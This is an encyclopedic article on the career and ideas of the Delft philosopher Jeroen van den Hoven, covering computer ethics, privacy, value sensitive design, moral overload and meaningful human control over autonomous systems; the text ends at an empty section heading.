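# Jeroen van den Hoven: Career of a Dutch Philosopher of Technology

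## Doctorate, early ideas and the founding of a journal

Jeroen van den Hoven, born in Rotterdam in 1957, is a Dutch philosopher and professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology. He writes about the ethics of information technology, especially who is responsible for decisions people make on a computer's advice. He developed his first views in Rotterdam during the 1990s. He later moved to Delft, where he worked on value sensitive design (an approach that considers moral values throughout the design of a technology) and artificial intelligence.

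Computer ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies questions raised by the design and use of computers and digital information. Stealing a computer raises no issue for the field, as Weckert remarks in *Computer Ethics* (2007), an anthology of the field's main essays, but breaking into someone's account does, because it resembles burglary although the intruder never physically enters anything. In the early 1990s people in the field still disagreed about what it was. The American philosopher James Moor had argued in 1985 that computers create "policy vacuums", situations for which nobody has yet made rules, and that ethicists should help to fill them. Donald Gotterbarn wanted to centre the field on the duties of computing professionals to their clients, much as medical ethics centres on doctor and patient. Weckert describes most of the philosophical work as reactive, with ethicists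 judging a technology after it had come into use and caused trouble.

Van den Hoven was then assistant professor of applied ethics and philosophy of informatics at Erasmus University Rotterdam. From 1 September 1993 to 30 June 1994 he was a fellow of the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS), where by his own account he analysed the concepts of privacy, autonomy, responsibility and justice. He took his doctorate at Erasmus in 1995 with a 219-page thesis, *Information technology and moral philosophy*. His 1994 article "Towards ethical principles for designing politico-administrative information systems", which Weckert reprints, is organised around the same four concepts. In it he referred readers to a forthcoming Rotterdam work, *Applied Ethics, Information Technology and Public Policy*, for the detailed arguments. This was probably the thesis under an earlier title.

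### Responsibility before the moment of use

Van den Hoven's argument about responsibility starts with a benefit of computers, which is that they let people reason and decide beyond their unaided powers. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he calls this "epistemic empowerment". He worries that people come to act on more than they can answer for. Kant held that everyone ought to think for himself, but it is far from obvious what that requires of someone who sits in front of a screen all day.

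Van den Hoven's 1994 article starts from the premise that people do not choose their beliefs. An operator who reads "pressure 500" on a display comes to believe, other things being equal, that the pressure is 500. A police officer whose terminal lists a car as stolen comes to believe that someone stole it. To the extent that the operator and the officer were not free to believe otherwise, nobody can blame them for their beliefs.

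He adds epistemic dependence, the position of a person who must rely on a computer's output without being able to check it. He took the notion from the philosopher John Hardwig and wrote it as a formula. A user B depends on a system A for a claim p exactly when good grounds for thinking that A is justified in holding p are enough to justify B in believing p. The user's reasons are therefore second-hand. Someone who could check p might also satisfy the formula. The inability to check comes from the conditions of work, which van den Hoven calls narrow embedding. The user cannot see inside the system, has to decide under pressure, works with software that may contain errors, and cannot question the machine as one questions a human expert.

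Van den Hoven calls a user who is both dependent and narrowly embedded "epistemically enslaved", a deliberately harsh phrase. Such a user can still override the system, but would be taking a moral risk that he cannot justify at that moment, because he has no grounds of his own for rejecting the output.

If the moment of use is too late for users to exercise responsibility, they have to exercise it earlier, and van den Hoven states two duties. Users who know that they will be in this position ought to endorse a system's output only after investigating whether it is acceptable, and the expense of the investigation should be in proportion to the harm they could reasonably expect if the output proved wrong. Designers ought to build systems that leave users able to do this. Ig Snellen put it to him that where many lives are at stake, the investigation would become so expensive that nobody could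 ever introduce the system. Van den Hoven agreed and thought this supported the principle, because it explained the hesitation at the time over fly-by-wire controls in civil aviation.

His main case is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The operators of its Aegis combat system had to accept or override the system's output, and they misidentified the airliner as an enemy aircraft. They could not inspect the software, which was too complex for a mathematical proof of soundness. They had split seconds to decide, could not query the system, and could have noticed only gross malfunctions, such as smoke coming out of the keyboard. An officer who doubted the identification and held fire would have risked the ship on a doubt he could not justify. Yet investigators found no software error or hardware fault. The large screen did not show the altitude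 of flying objects in real time. If it had, the misidentification would probably not have occurred, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended more work on the displays. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the system's designers, who had finished their work long before the ship met the airliner. The case supports this conclusion better than it supports the premise about belief, because the computer had not produced a false reading that the crew were bound to believe, and they instead drew a false conclusion from badly presented data.

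In a 1998 version, van den Hoven added "meta-task responsibility", the duty of anyone with a task to ensure that conditions allow them to do it, and to do it without causing harm. An operator who says "I could not have known" then has at best a partial excuse, because she also had a duty to examine the conditions she would be working under.

In *How to be a responsible slave*, published in the journal that van den Hoven edits, Rooksby (2009) objected that users stay responsible for trusting the machine. She points out that on van den Hoven's definitions people are epistemically enslaved to their car mechanics, power tools and glasses, yet nobody supposes that this removes their responsibility. She then distinguishes believing something from accepting it, following the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. For example, an air traffic controller might see a plane heading for a runway that the system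 shows as clear. The controller may not believe the system, but she may still rationally accept its output and act on it because it is usually more reliable than she is. Afterwards she can defend deferring to the system as reasonable, but she cannot say that anything compelled her to do it.

People who cannot help believing something can still choose how to act on it. Rooksby discusses van den Hoven's example of French police officers who shot and killed a driver because a computer wrongly listed his car as stolen. Even if the officers could not help believing the listing, it did not include an instruction to shoot, and they are responsible for shooting if less deadly options were open to them.

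This is a good objection to the word "enslaved", and to the claim Rooksby finds in the 1998 version that such users lose their status as autonomous moral persons. It is weaker against the 1994 argument, because Rooksby grants that a user may have no reasonable alternative to accepting the output, and van den Hoven needs little more than that to move part of the responsibility to an earlier time.

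It is still disputed who should then carry the responsibility. Rooksby thinks meta-task responsibility asks too much of individuals. A clerk cannot find the bugs in a system that even its designers cannot guarantee to be free of error, or tell whether a false figure came from the software or from a superior who entered it on purpose. One of van den Hoven's examples supports her view. During the Vietnam War, computers in the field were programmed to report raids over neutral Cambodia to the Pentagon as raids over Vietnam, and no junior user could have been expected to expose that. Rooksby would place the duty on the organisation as a whole, which can assign it to particular people and give them time, training and a channel for complaints. Van den Hoven went on using the idea, and in *Designing for Responsibility*, Sattlegger, Bharosa and van den Hoven (2022) applied a framework of task responsibilities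 to automated decisions in government.

### What to do with moral theories

The 1994 article also contains an early version of his view of method, in a joke about wine. "Serve Bordeaux at room temperature" was sound advice in 1890, but the same advice spoils the wine in a centrally heated house in 1990. Van den Hoven thought that changed circumstances had likewise made the concepts of autonomy, responsibility, privacy and justice outdated, and that philosophers would have to rebuild them before applying them to computers. He wrote on method in *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology*, for the 1996 ETHICOMP conference, and gave a fuller statement of his view in a 2010 handbook chapter.

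In *The use of normative theories in computer ethics*, van den Hoven examines what happens when someone applies a ready-made moral theory to a practical case. His example is the ultra-violent computer game, in which players run extermination camps or kill for snuff films. Many parents feel that something is wrong with such games. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, finds only virtual suffering. She may reply that the games make players violent, but van den Hoven regards the evidence as inconclusive, and a proven effect on a few people would still have to outweigh the enjoyment of millions. A Kantian, who asks whether an act treats a person as a mere instrument, finds no victim except perhaps the player. He can extend the theory by using Kant's argument that cruelty to animals corrodes a person's character and so leads to cruelty to humans. An Aristotelian does better by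 saying that such play cultivates the wrong sort of character. Yet van den Hoven adds that if someone did prove that players turn violent in the real world, people would stop worrying about character and immediately return to counting harms.

This example is a weaker refutation of utilitarianism than it looks. It counts against a theory that cannot account for the parents' unease only if that unease is justified, and a utilitarian might say it is misplaced. The example does show how little the choice of a theory settles, since which theory fits depends on the facts of the case and on how one describes it. Copying a program for someone can be described as "helping a friend" or as "violating a morally acceptable law to gain some benefit".

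Van den Hoven starts from value pluralism rather than a ready-made theory. He follows Thomas Nagel, who distinguished five types of value: utility, general rights, special obligations, commitment to one's own projects, and perfectionist ends (ideals of how a human being should be). No type outranks the others in every case. This is not relativism, because arguments can still be better or worse. People must explain why they hold their moral beliefs, rid themselves of error and bias as far as they can, and judge two cases differently only if they can name some other difference between them. Within these limits, they use a method called wide reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles, judgements about cases and background knowledge to one another until they form a coherent whole.

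For practical work he recommends moderately general theories, such as John Rawls's theory of justice or the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are able to do and be. These theories already deal with institutions and indicate which facts to gather. Before anyone applies them, someone has to fix any unclear concepts. A government that pays for "online democracy", for example, needs to specify which kind of democracy it means. Direct democracy requires voting software, deliberation requires places where citizens can argue, and a democracy in which citizens can contest decisions requires access to information and a way to protest.

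The last element is design. In the trolley problem, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Engineers tend to reply that this is a "stupid piece of infrastructure" that somebody should have built differently. Van den Hoven admits that this reply breaks the rules of the thought experiment, but he thinks it is the right one if the aim is to prevent deaths, because hundreds of earlier choices lead to a real dilemma.

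The method does not rank the five types of value when they conflict. He acknowledges this gap and falls back on practical wisdom, which he describes as "notoriously elusive". Two careful people can weigh the same considerations and reach different conclusions, and neither can show the other wrong unless one of them has made a mistake of fact or logic.

### Why protect personal data?

Privacy was one of the worn-out concepts, and his view of it changed. In 1994 he justified it on a single ground. Other people's judgements press on a person's view of himself, and privacy gives him room to experiment with his moral identity. Where a data-protection rule did not serve that purpose, he wrote, claims to privacy should give way to the public interest and average utility. His 1997 paper, *Privacy and the Varieties of Moral Wrong-doing in an Information Age*, and its 1999 successor, "Privacy and the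 Varieties of Informational Wrongdoing", replaced this single ground with several.

The 1999 paper, also in Weckert's anthology, starts from a dispute between liberals and communitarians. Communitarians object that privacy shelters free riders, people who enjoy public goods without contributing to them. They also object that liberals defend privacy on behalf of a self that chooses its identity in isolation from any community, when no such self exists. Van den Hoven avoids the dispute by setting aside the question of what privacy is. In *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data*, van den Hoven (2009) compares asking why we protect personal data with asking why we protect nuclear reactors, medieval manuscripts, babies and bird sanctuaries. Each of these needs protection for a different reason, and he finds four reasons to protect personal data.

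*Information-based harm* is the plainest. It occurs when, for example, a thief uses someone's details to empty a bank account or a stalker finds a victim through an online database. His gravest example, from the 2009 chapter, is the well-organised Dutch population register, which the Nazi occupiers used to find and deport Jews. He says this calls for security, and that it would be strange to call it a violation of privacy. John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict liberty to prevent harm to others is enough to justify the restriction.

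*Informational inequality* arises in the market for data. A customer who buys a coffee also hands over a record of the purchase, often without knowing what the record is worth or what she has consented to. Data-protection law can make the exchange fair by requiring openness and notification.

Van den Hoven explains *informational injustice* by drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different spheres of life distribute their goods by different rules. Medical treatment, for instance, is distributed by need, and commercial goods by free exchange. Injustice occurs when an advantage in one sphere is used to gain advantages in another. Van den Hoven applies this to information: patients accept doctors using their records to cure people, but object if an employer or a mortgage lender sees those records. They would object even to a well-meant transfer, as when a librarian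 who knows a reader's cholesterol level recommends a book on low-fat meals.

The last of these is *moral autonomy*, the capacity to shape one's own moral biography without the critical gaze and interference of others. People are wronged in this way when others impose a fixed picture on them, as when officials or companies treat a person as nothing more than the profile in their files. Van den Hoven rejects the objection that an accurate profile wrongs nobody. He argues that no file is accurate in the relevant sense, because it records facts about a person but not what those facts mean to that person, and because people are always trying to become something other than what they are. In the strict sense, he uses the word "privacy" only for this case.

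Communitarians can accept everything on the list except moral autonomy, which depends on the disputed liberal self. In the 1994 account, a rule that did nothing for moral identity had to yield to average utility. The list improves on this in practice, because such a rule may now rest on preventing harm, or on fairness or justice.

The argument from spheres is the most original of the four, but also the least finished, because it needs an account of where one sphere ends and the next begins. Van den Hoven criticises Helen Nissenbaum's related theory of "contextual integrity" for lacking, he says, any account of these boundaries. With Vincent Wiegel and Gert-Jan Lokhorst, he proposes writing each boundary as a list of permissions. In a hospital, for example, the janitor may not print patient records, and the nurse may not change laboratory results. Engineers can build such a list into software,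 but it records a boundary that people have already argued out case by case and gives no method for deciding where to draw it.

European law in 1995 defined personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. Van den Hoven noted in his thesis that investigators and marketers often start with a description, such as "the owner of a blue Ford in this postal area", and no particular person in mind. They then add details until the description fits a single person, and protection that begins only at that point comes too late.

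### CEPE and *Ethics and Information Technology*

The 1997 privacy paper appeared in *Computers & Society*, in the same issue as a report by David Preston and van den Hoven on a new conference, Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE). Van den Hoven co-founded the series and was its founding chair. The name reflected something of an agenda, to treat computer ethics as philosophy, at a time when part of the field focused mainly on professional codes of conduct.

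Van den Hoven then became founding editor-in-chief of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. The web page *Information Ethics* dates the journal to 1999 and lists three earlier ones, *The Information Society* (1981), the *Journal of Information Ethics* (1992) and *Science and Engineering Ethics* (1995). Its stated aims, reproduced on MyHuiban's page for the journal, are to advance the dialogue between moral philosophy and information and communication technology, and to help answer the ethical, social and political questions that arise from the adoption, use and development of that technology. The first volume included an essay by Luciano Floridi on the philosophical foundations of computer ethics and one by Arthur Kuflik on whether people who hand decisions to computers transfer authority rationally or abdicate it. Kuflik's question is close to van den Hoven's own about the user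 at the screen. Six of the 39 essays that Weckert chose to represent the field in 2007 came from the journal.

The co-editors are Lucas Introna of Lancaster University, Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Helen Nissenbaum of New York University. Lancaster University's *Ethics and Information Technology (Journal)* record dates Introna's editorship from 1998, the year before the first issue. In 2024, Springer's *Editors* page listed all three, with van den Hoven as editor-in-chief. The editorial board included Langdon Winner and Batya Friedman, who have both written about values in technical design. The journal was still inviting submissions in 2026. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Call for papers*, with a deadline of 23 April that year, names Georgy Ishmaev and Patrik Hummel as editors, but only of a collection on decentralised technologies. Van den Hoven was therefore certainly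 editor-in-chief up to 2024, and probably still was in 2026.

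## Delft and the case for designing with values

By 2007 van den Hoven had moved from Rotterdam to Delft. *ICT and Value Sensitive Design*, published that year, lists him as associate professor in the philosophy department and extraordinary professor, which in Dutch usage normally means the holder of a part-time or special chair. TU Delft's *Prof. dr. Jeroen van den Hoven*, a profile with publications up to November 2014, calls him professor of moral philosophy. By 2018, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Jeroen van den Hoven*, he was full professor of ethics and technology and a university professor, a rank that Dutch universities reserve for a few senior scholars.

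He was also vice-dean of the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management at some point between 2009 and 2013. The source is ITU's *Jeroen van den Hoven*, a speaker profile for a 2013 conference of the United Nations telecommunications agency. The profile mentions a prize he won in 2009, so it was written no earlier than that year. It may be older than the conference, because it describes him as advising the European commissioner Viviane Reding on digital media, a portfolio she gave up in 2010.

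He does not seem to have retired. He reached the Dutch state pension age of 67 in 2024, but WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, written that year or later, still lists both professorships in the present tense.

### What he took from Friedman, and what he added

*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* credits value sensitive design to Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, and *About VSD*, on the approach's own website, dates it to the 1990s. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and repeat them as they learn more. In the conceptual investigation, they identify who has a stake in the product and clarify what the values at issue mean. Stakeholders can include people who never use the product, such as a patient whose doctor types into a records system. In the empirical investigation, designers conduct interviews and surveys and test prototypes. In the technical investigation,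 they ask which values the existing technology promotes and what else engineers could build.

In 2007, Van den Hoven credited the idea to Friedman, Helen Nissenbaum, Terry Winograd and others, who showed in the mid-1990s that software can contain the biases of its makers. In *Ethics for the Digital Age* (2017), he traced the idea back further, to computer science at Stanford in the 1970s, and called Friedman one of the first to formulate it.

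Van den Hoven mainly contributed philosophical argument, starting with what ethicists should work on. For much of the twentieth century they analysed the meaning of words like "good" and "ought". In the 1960s, especially in the United States, they turned to public questions such as the Vietnam War and civil rights, and later abortion. Van den Hoven thinks they should next turn to design, taking part while engineers are still choosing architectures and standards, before those choices become hard to undo. He calls this "front-loading ethics". In *Designing in Ethics* (2017), van den Hoven, Miller and Pogge extend the idea beyond technology. Their main claim is that ethicists who want to change anything must help design the institutions, infrastructure and technology that shape people's choices, not just state principles. At Delft the approach is called design for values, a term his colleague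 van de Poel uses in *Design for values* for several related methods.

All of this presupposes that technology is not morally neutral. Van den Hoven's best example is a widely used mapping algorithm that fills in the hollows in a landscape because it cannot otherwise calculate which way water flows. Many of those hollows are isolated wetlands, home to species that live in few other places. The wetlands do not appear on the resulting map, so planners who rely on it may build on them. He adds that some local authorities may welcome this, since environmentalists will not protest if they do not know the wetlands are threatened.

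The algorithm is a better example than the more famous one van den Hoven borrows from Langdon Winner, because it doesn't depend on what the programmers thought about wetlands. Winner's example is the low overpasses that Robert Moses built over New York parkways, which kept buses, and so mostly poor and black passengers, away from Jones Beach. Historians still argue about whether Moses intended this, as van den Hoven concedes. The algorithm shows that code has moral consequences, which is a weaker claim than that code contains values, but it is enough to make designers responsible for those consequences.

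Engineers who address ethics at the start of a project can still change almost anything, but they must make decisions when they know least about the effects. By the time they know the effects, they can change very little. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, and van den Hoven admits that it makes the approach harder than it sounds.

### From privacy to a checkable requirement

Engineers cannot build a value like privacy directly. Van den Hoven proposes breaking such values down into what he calls "moral specs", the way engineers already break down vague demands like reliability. He illustrates this with van de Poel's values hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

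The Dutch smart electricity meter shows why he thinks this matters. The government wanted to put one in every household to make the grid more efficient and help meet the European Union's emission targets for 2020. Electricity companies would be able to predict peaks in demand and flatten them. The meter could record consumption every seven seconds and store the data in company databases. With some effort, an analyst could have worked out which film a household had watched that evening. Privacy groups called it a spying device, and in 2009 the upper house of parliament rejected the plan on data-protection grounds. The European Commission feared that other countries would follow.

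Van den Hoven does not work the hierarchy through for the meter, but it might go like this:

| Level | For the smart meter |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy |
| Norm | The electricity company must not be able to learn what people do at home |
| Requirement | Seven-second readings stay inside the meter |
| Requirement | For billing, the meter sends one total per billing period |
| Requirement | For predicting peaks, the company receives only the sum for a whole neighbourhood |

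A tester can check these requirements, unlike "respects privacy", by capturing the data that leaves the meter and looking for anything more detailed than they allow. The last requirement also serves the other value, efficiency, because a company needs to know when a neighbourhood will use power, not who is running the washing machine. It is also technically plausible. Van den Hoven cites work by Flavio Garcia and Bart Jacobs on metering with homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

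Each step down the table requires a decision that the level above does not dictate. For example, privacy also supports the norm that nobody should have a meter installed without their consent, which leads to a right of refusal but not to encryption. The hierarchy makes these decisions visible so that other people can dispute them.

The upper house also rejected the national electronic patient record, a more expensive project, in 2011. It had taken ten years of preparation and an estimated 300 million euros, and might have made patients safer, but senators objected on grounds of privacy and security. Van den Hoven concludes that if the engineers had built privacy into both systems from the start, the problems "would probably not have arisen". This would plausibly have resolved the concerns about the meter's data, but it is less certain that it would have changed the votes. Householders may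 object to a compulsory meter however little it reveals, and senators may distrust a safeguard they cannot check.

### A duty to innovate

A better meter could have served both privacy and the grid. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012) make a general argument from cases like this in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*.

Moral overload occurs when someone has several moral obligations and cannot meet them all at once. The economist Timur Kuran, who introduced the term, defined it by the options open to a person at a given moment. Each of her values sets a minimum, and the options that meet every minimum form her moral opportunity set. If that set is empty, she is overloaded and will violate one of her own values whatever she does.

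The article focuses more on what happens after she chooses than on which option she should choose, the question most philosophers ask about such dilemmas. Even the right choice leaves a "moral residue", the guilt or regret about a duty she did not fulfil, which gives her a reason to avoid the same position in future. People cope in many ways, such as making up for the lapse later, persuading themselves that there was no conflict, or avoiding situations where they would have to choose. They can also lower their standards, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom the article quotes, calls doing so just to escape dilemmas "an abdication of morality". Kuran's list of strategies omits the one that interests engineers, enlarging the set of options.

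The argument for a duty to do this relies on a principle of the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus: people ought to act in such a way that, if they ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they can do both. In symbols this is

O(OA & OB → M(A & B)),

where O stands for "it ought to be that" and M for "it is possible that". What is possible depends on the technology people have. A and B may be impossible together with an old technology and possible with a new one. If the new technology is the only way to do both, then people who are bound by A and B ought to look for it.

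The article's simplest example is a parent who feels obliged to go to the new neighbours' house-warming party but has to look after a baby and can't find a babysitter. In ancient Greece the parent would have had to neglect one of these duties, but a baby monitor makes it possible to fulfil both. The article also argues that Germany became a leader in environmental technology because the Green Party insisted in the 1960s on reconciling growth with environmental protection. The date is wrong, since the German Greens founded their party only in 1980, but the point about political pressure does not depend on the decade.

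Van den Hoven later restated the principle to distinguish between present and future. If we cannot meet both of two obligations now, but innovation can change the world so that we can meet both later, we have an obligation to innovate now. Philosophers usually hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The duty to innovate is an exception because people may have it without knowing whether they will succeed, so in practice it is a duty to try. The article treats engineers' duty to innovate as a case of van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility, which now covers other people's ability to do their duty as well as one's own.

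Marcus's principle alone does not establish a duty to innovate. One can satisfy it by making A and B possible together, but also by making sure that one never has both obligations, as a careful person does by not promising to be in two places at once. The article accepts this for promises. To derive a duty to innovate, it has to add that a society is not free to decline some obligations, such as protecting both security and privacy. The principle also doesn't limit how much money and time should go into looking for a new technology. These resources are then not available for other obligations, so the duty to innovate can itself contribute to moral overload.

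### Conflicts that no design removes

The baby monitor is an easy case because the design sacrifices nothing. The article also discusses "smart" security cameras, which restrict who can see personal data while still letting the police use the system. These may be good enough for someone who worries about misuse of the footage, but for someone who minds being filmed at all, they only reduce the conflict. In Kuran's terms, whether the cameras are good enough depends on where each person sets the minimum for privacy, which is not for engineers to decide.

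No invention could resolve some other conflicts. Accountability and confidentiality are among the article's examples of values that engineers have to reconcile. Suppose an employee reports a manager for fraud, and the manager ought to be able to learn who accused him, but the employee ought to remain anonymous to him. No software can both tell the manager the name and keep it from him. The best compromise may be for a trusted third party who knows the name to question the employee, but this would still leave a moral residue. Van den Hoven's principle does not cover this case, because it applies only to conflicts caused by a *contingent* state of the world, one that could have been otherwise.

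The article accepts that hunger is arguably a matter of how people distribute food, income and land more than of how much food they can grow. Better crops would then be a "technological fix", a technical answer to a social problem, and might distract people from the real problem.

New technology also creates conflicts. Nuclear power reduces greenhouse gas emissions but leaves waste that people will have to store for thousands of years. Prenatal diagnosis gives parents a new choice, in which the value of a life may conflict with the wish to prevent suffering. A more accurate test would inform them better, but they would still have to choose. The article questions whether such a technology satisfies the principle, and concludes more narrowly that innovation is moral progress when it improves matters on every relevant value. This claim is hard to deny, but applying it in advance is difficult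 because new technologies tend to make values relevant that nobody had considered.

*Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* applies the idea to governments under time pressure, which had to slow infections without causing mass unemployment and trace infected people without invading their privacy. Some of these dilemmas were false and had creative solutions. Others were real by the time ministers faced them, but earlier decisions, such as cuts to health budgets, had made them more likely. This supports van den Hoven's emphasis on acting early, although the remedy in that example was hospital funding, not a new device.

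### Whose values?

The main objection to value sensitive design came from one of van den Hoven's own doctoral students. *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (Huits, 2010) has a chapter called "What Values in Design?", which includes a section titled "Will VSD do?". She published an article with the chapter's title in 2011 under the name Noëmi Manders-Huits. She objects that the method has designers find out what stakeholders value but gives them no way to decide whether stakeholders *ought* to value it, or whose values should prevail when they disagree. According to *Ethics and Values in Design*, the method risks the naturalistic fallacy, which is to treat a value as justified because people hold it. If a survey had found that most Dutch households would trade their seven-second readings for a discount, the designers would still not know whether the meter should collect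 the readings.

*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) cites her for the further complaints that practitioners claim a moral authority they have not earned and that the method cannot justify trade-offs between values. In *Values and Pragmatic Action*, Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009) describe practical problems in two attempts to bring ethics into technical design teams. Someone on the team had to advocate for values, but it was unclear what this person's role was and what justified their list of values.

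In a 2017 chapter, Van den Hoven replies to two related charges. These are moralism, the complaint that designers should not build values in, and relativism, the complaint that values vary too much for anyone to choose among them. He answers both by pointing out that no technology is neutral. Engineers who refuse to discuss values will still build some in, and commercial pressure, routine or bad intentions will determine which ones. It is better to state the values openly, see how they work out in practice and adjust.

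This is a good answer to moralism. It shows that designers should choose values deliberately, but Manders-Huits asked which values they should choose, and why. Van den Hoven often writes of "shared" moral values, yet in the same chapter he mentions research suggesting that even Europeans have no stable set of them. His best available reply is the wide reflective equilibrium of his earlier work, which gives designers a way to criticise what stakeholders want but doesn't guarantee agreement. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) repeats the objection that the method is poorly equipped to tell defensible values from users' preferences.

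Iris van Rooij, a Dutch cognitive scientist, has a more political complaint about work that goes by such names. Van Rooij (2025), in *Waardengedreven AI* ("Value-driven AI"), argues that research which profits from the hype around artificial intelligence, without taking responsibility for naming the harm it does, is a form of "whitewashing". She was writing about the field in general, not about van den Hoven, but her criticism raises the question of what the members of any design programme do when the right decision is not to build the thing. Design for values does not forbid that conclusion. But van den Hoven defines responsible innovation by the new options it creates, and people who come to a project as designers will usually look for a better design.

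### The centres and the research programme

In 2007 van den Hoven became founding scientific director of the 3TU Centre for Ethics and Technology, shared by the three Dutch technical universities at Delft, Eindhoven and Twente. He led it until 2013. It became the 4TU Centre after Wageningen joined. Much of its output came from doctoral students. 4TU lists a series of theses that reached its eighth volume in 2013 and its eleventh in 2016. Huits's thesis is the fourth volume and was part of "Values in Engineering and Society", a programme Delft ran with the centre. The fifth is Behnam Taebi's *Nuclear Power and Justice between Generations*, on the waste problem that the moral overload article uses as an example. One thesis in the series contains the main objection to the approach, which is to the centre's credit.

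He also founded the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation and chaired it until 2016. Responsible innovation means organising research and development so that moral and social concerns shape the product from the start. By his account, an innovation process is responsible only if the people involved can find out their options and the likely consequences, judge both by moral values, and turn those judgments into design requirements. He co-edited the collection *Responsible Innovation 1* (2014) and chaired a European expert group on the same subject.

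He became scientific director of the Delft Design for Values Institute, probably around 2019. His profile for the 2018 privacy conference lists other directorships but not this one, while Data Science Summer School's *Speaker Details*, from 2019, includes it. In 2015 he, Pieter Vermaas and van de Poel edited the handbook that supports the institute's work. Delft Design for Values publishes abstracts of chapters on design for values, including one by van de Poel on what designers can do when different values favour different designs.

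The Delft Digital Ethics Centre came next, with the narrower task of turning ethical principles for digital technology into design requirements. Van den Hoven became its scientific director sometime after the 2019 profile, which does not mention the role. WHO listed it as his current post in 2024 or later.

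## Advice on artificial intelligence, and honours

Much of van den Hoven's work on artificial intelligence (AI) concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats had already made popular. As armed forces acquired weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, critics demanded that people keep such control over the use of force. Many governments agreed, but nobody had explained in detail what it was, so lawyers did not know what to prohibit and engineers did not know what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition meant for cars and care robots as well as weapons. Van den Hoven conceived the approach, and his Delft colleague Filippo Santoni de Sio developed it and led the writing.

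### Tracking and tracing

The definition comes from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone collapse in the street may know he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house, because his decisions do not respond to that reason. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process by which people act, and apply the same two conditions to the system and the people around it.

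Under the *tracking* condition, the system has to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Van den Hoven takes the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would have believed otherwise had it been false. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that seemed to have learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. Its answers were right, but they tracked the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs rather than the animals, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

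For a weapon, tracking requires the system to register children near the target if there are any, and to report none if there are none. It also requires the attack to stop or go ahead according to the commander's moral reasons.

The relevant reasons need not be the user's. An automated car, for example, should obey the traffic rules even if its passenger is in a hurry. Designers can also improve tracking without changing the software. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that separates cars from cyclists.

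The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where we trace a driver's responsibility for a crash back to an earlier decision to drink. The condition reuses van den Hoven's idea of meta-task responsibility from the 1990s, but adds that the same person must have both kinds of understanding. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the whole condition. If the weapon then kills civilians, there is a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no one is properly responsible.

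### Why a person at the controls is not enough

A few weeks after the paper appeared, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel and physically able to brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the simple view that the ability to intervene is enough for control, because a person may have it and still lack the information, options or psychological capacity to intervene well. At worst, the person's job amounts to "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they quote from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre.

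The car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the best possible reason for stopping. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person. The driver needs training for the role, and the car's design has to make it feasible for her to act on that responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers need psychological evidence about whether drivers are able and motivated to take over when the car prompts them.

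Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, wants a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that following a procedure would give commanders the understanding they need. Before using such a weapon, a commander would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it could comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. They conclude that robots of 2018 that began attacks unsupervised on an open battlefield would not be under meaningful human control, but that future weapons might be in suitably restricted operations.

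A war criminal can also meet both conditions. In the paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They count this as meaningful human control because the commander understands the weapon and it does what the commander wants. They accept this result because the commander is plainly to blame and they never claimed that control guarantees good behaviour.

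Counting a criminal's weapon as under meaningful human control fits poorly with the word "moral" in the tracking condition, because the advantage gained from an unlawful attack is hardly a moral reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports an argument that a system must track the reasons people ought to act on, not just those they do act on. On that reading, the weapon is outside meaningful human control but the criminal is still fully responsible, even though the definition was supposed to tie control and responsibility together.

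### When the reasons run out

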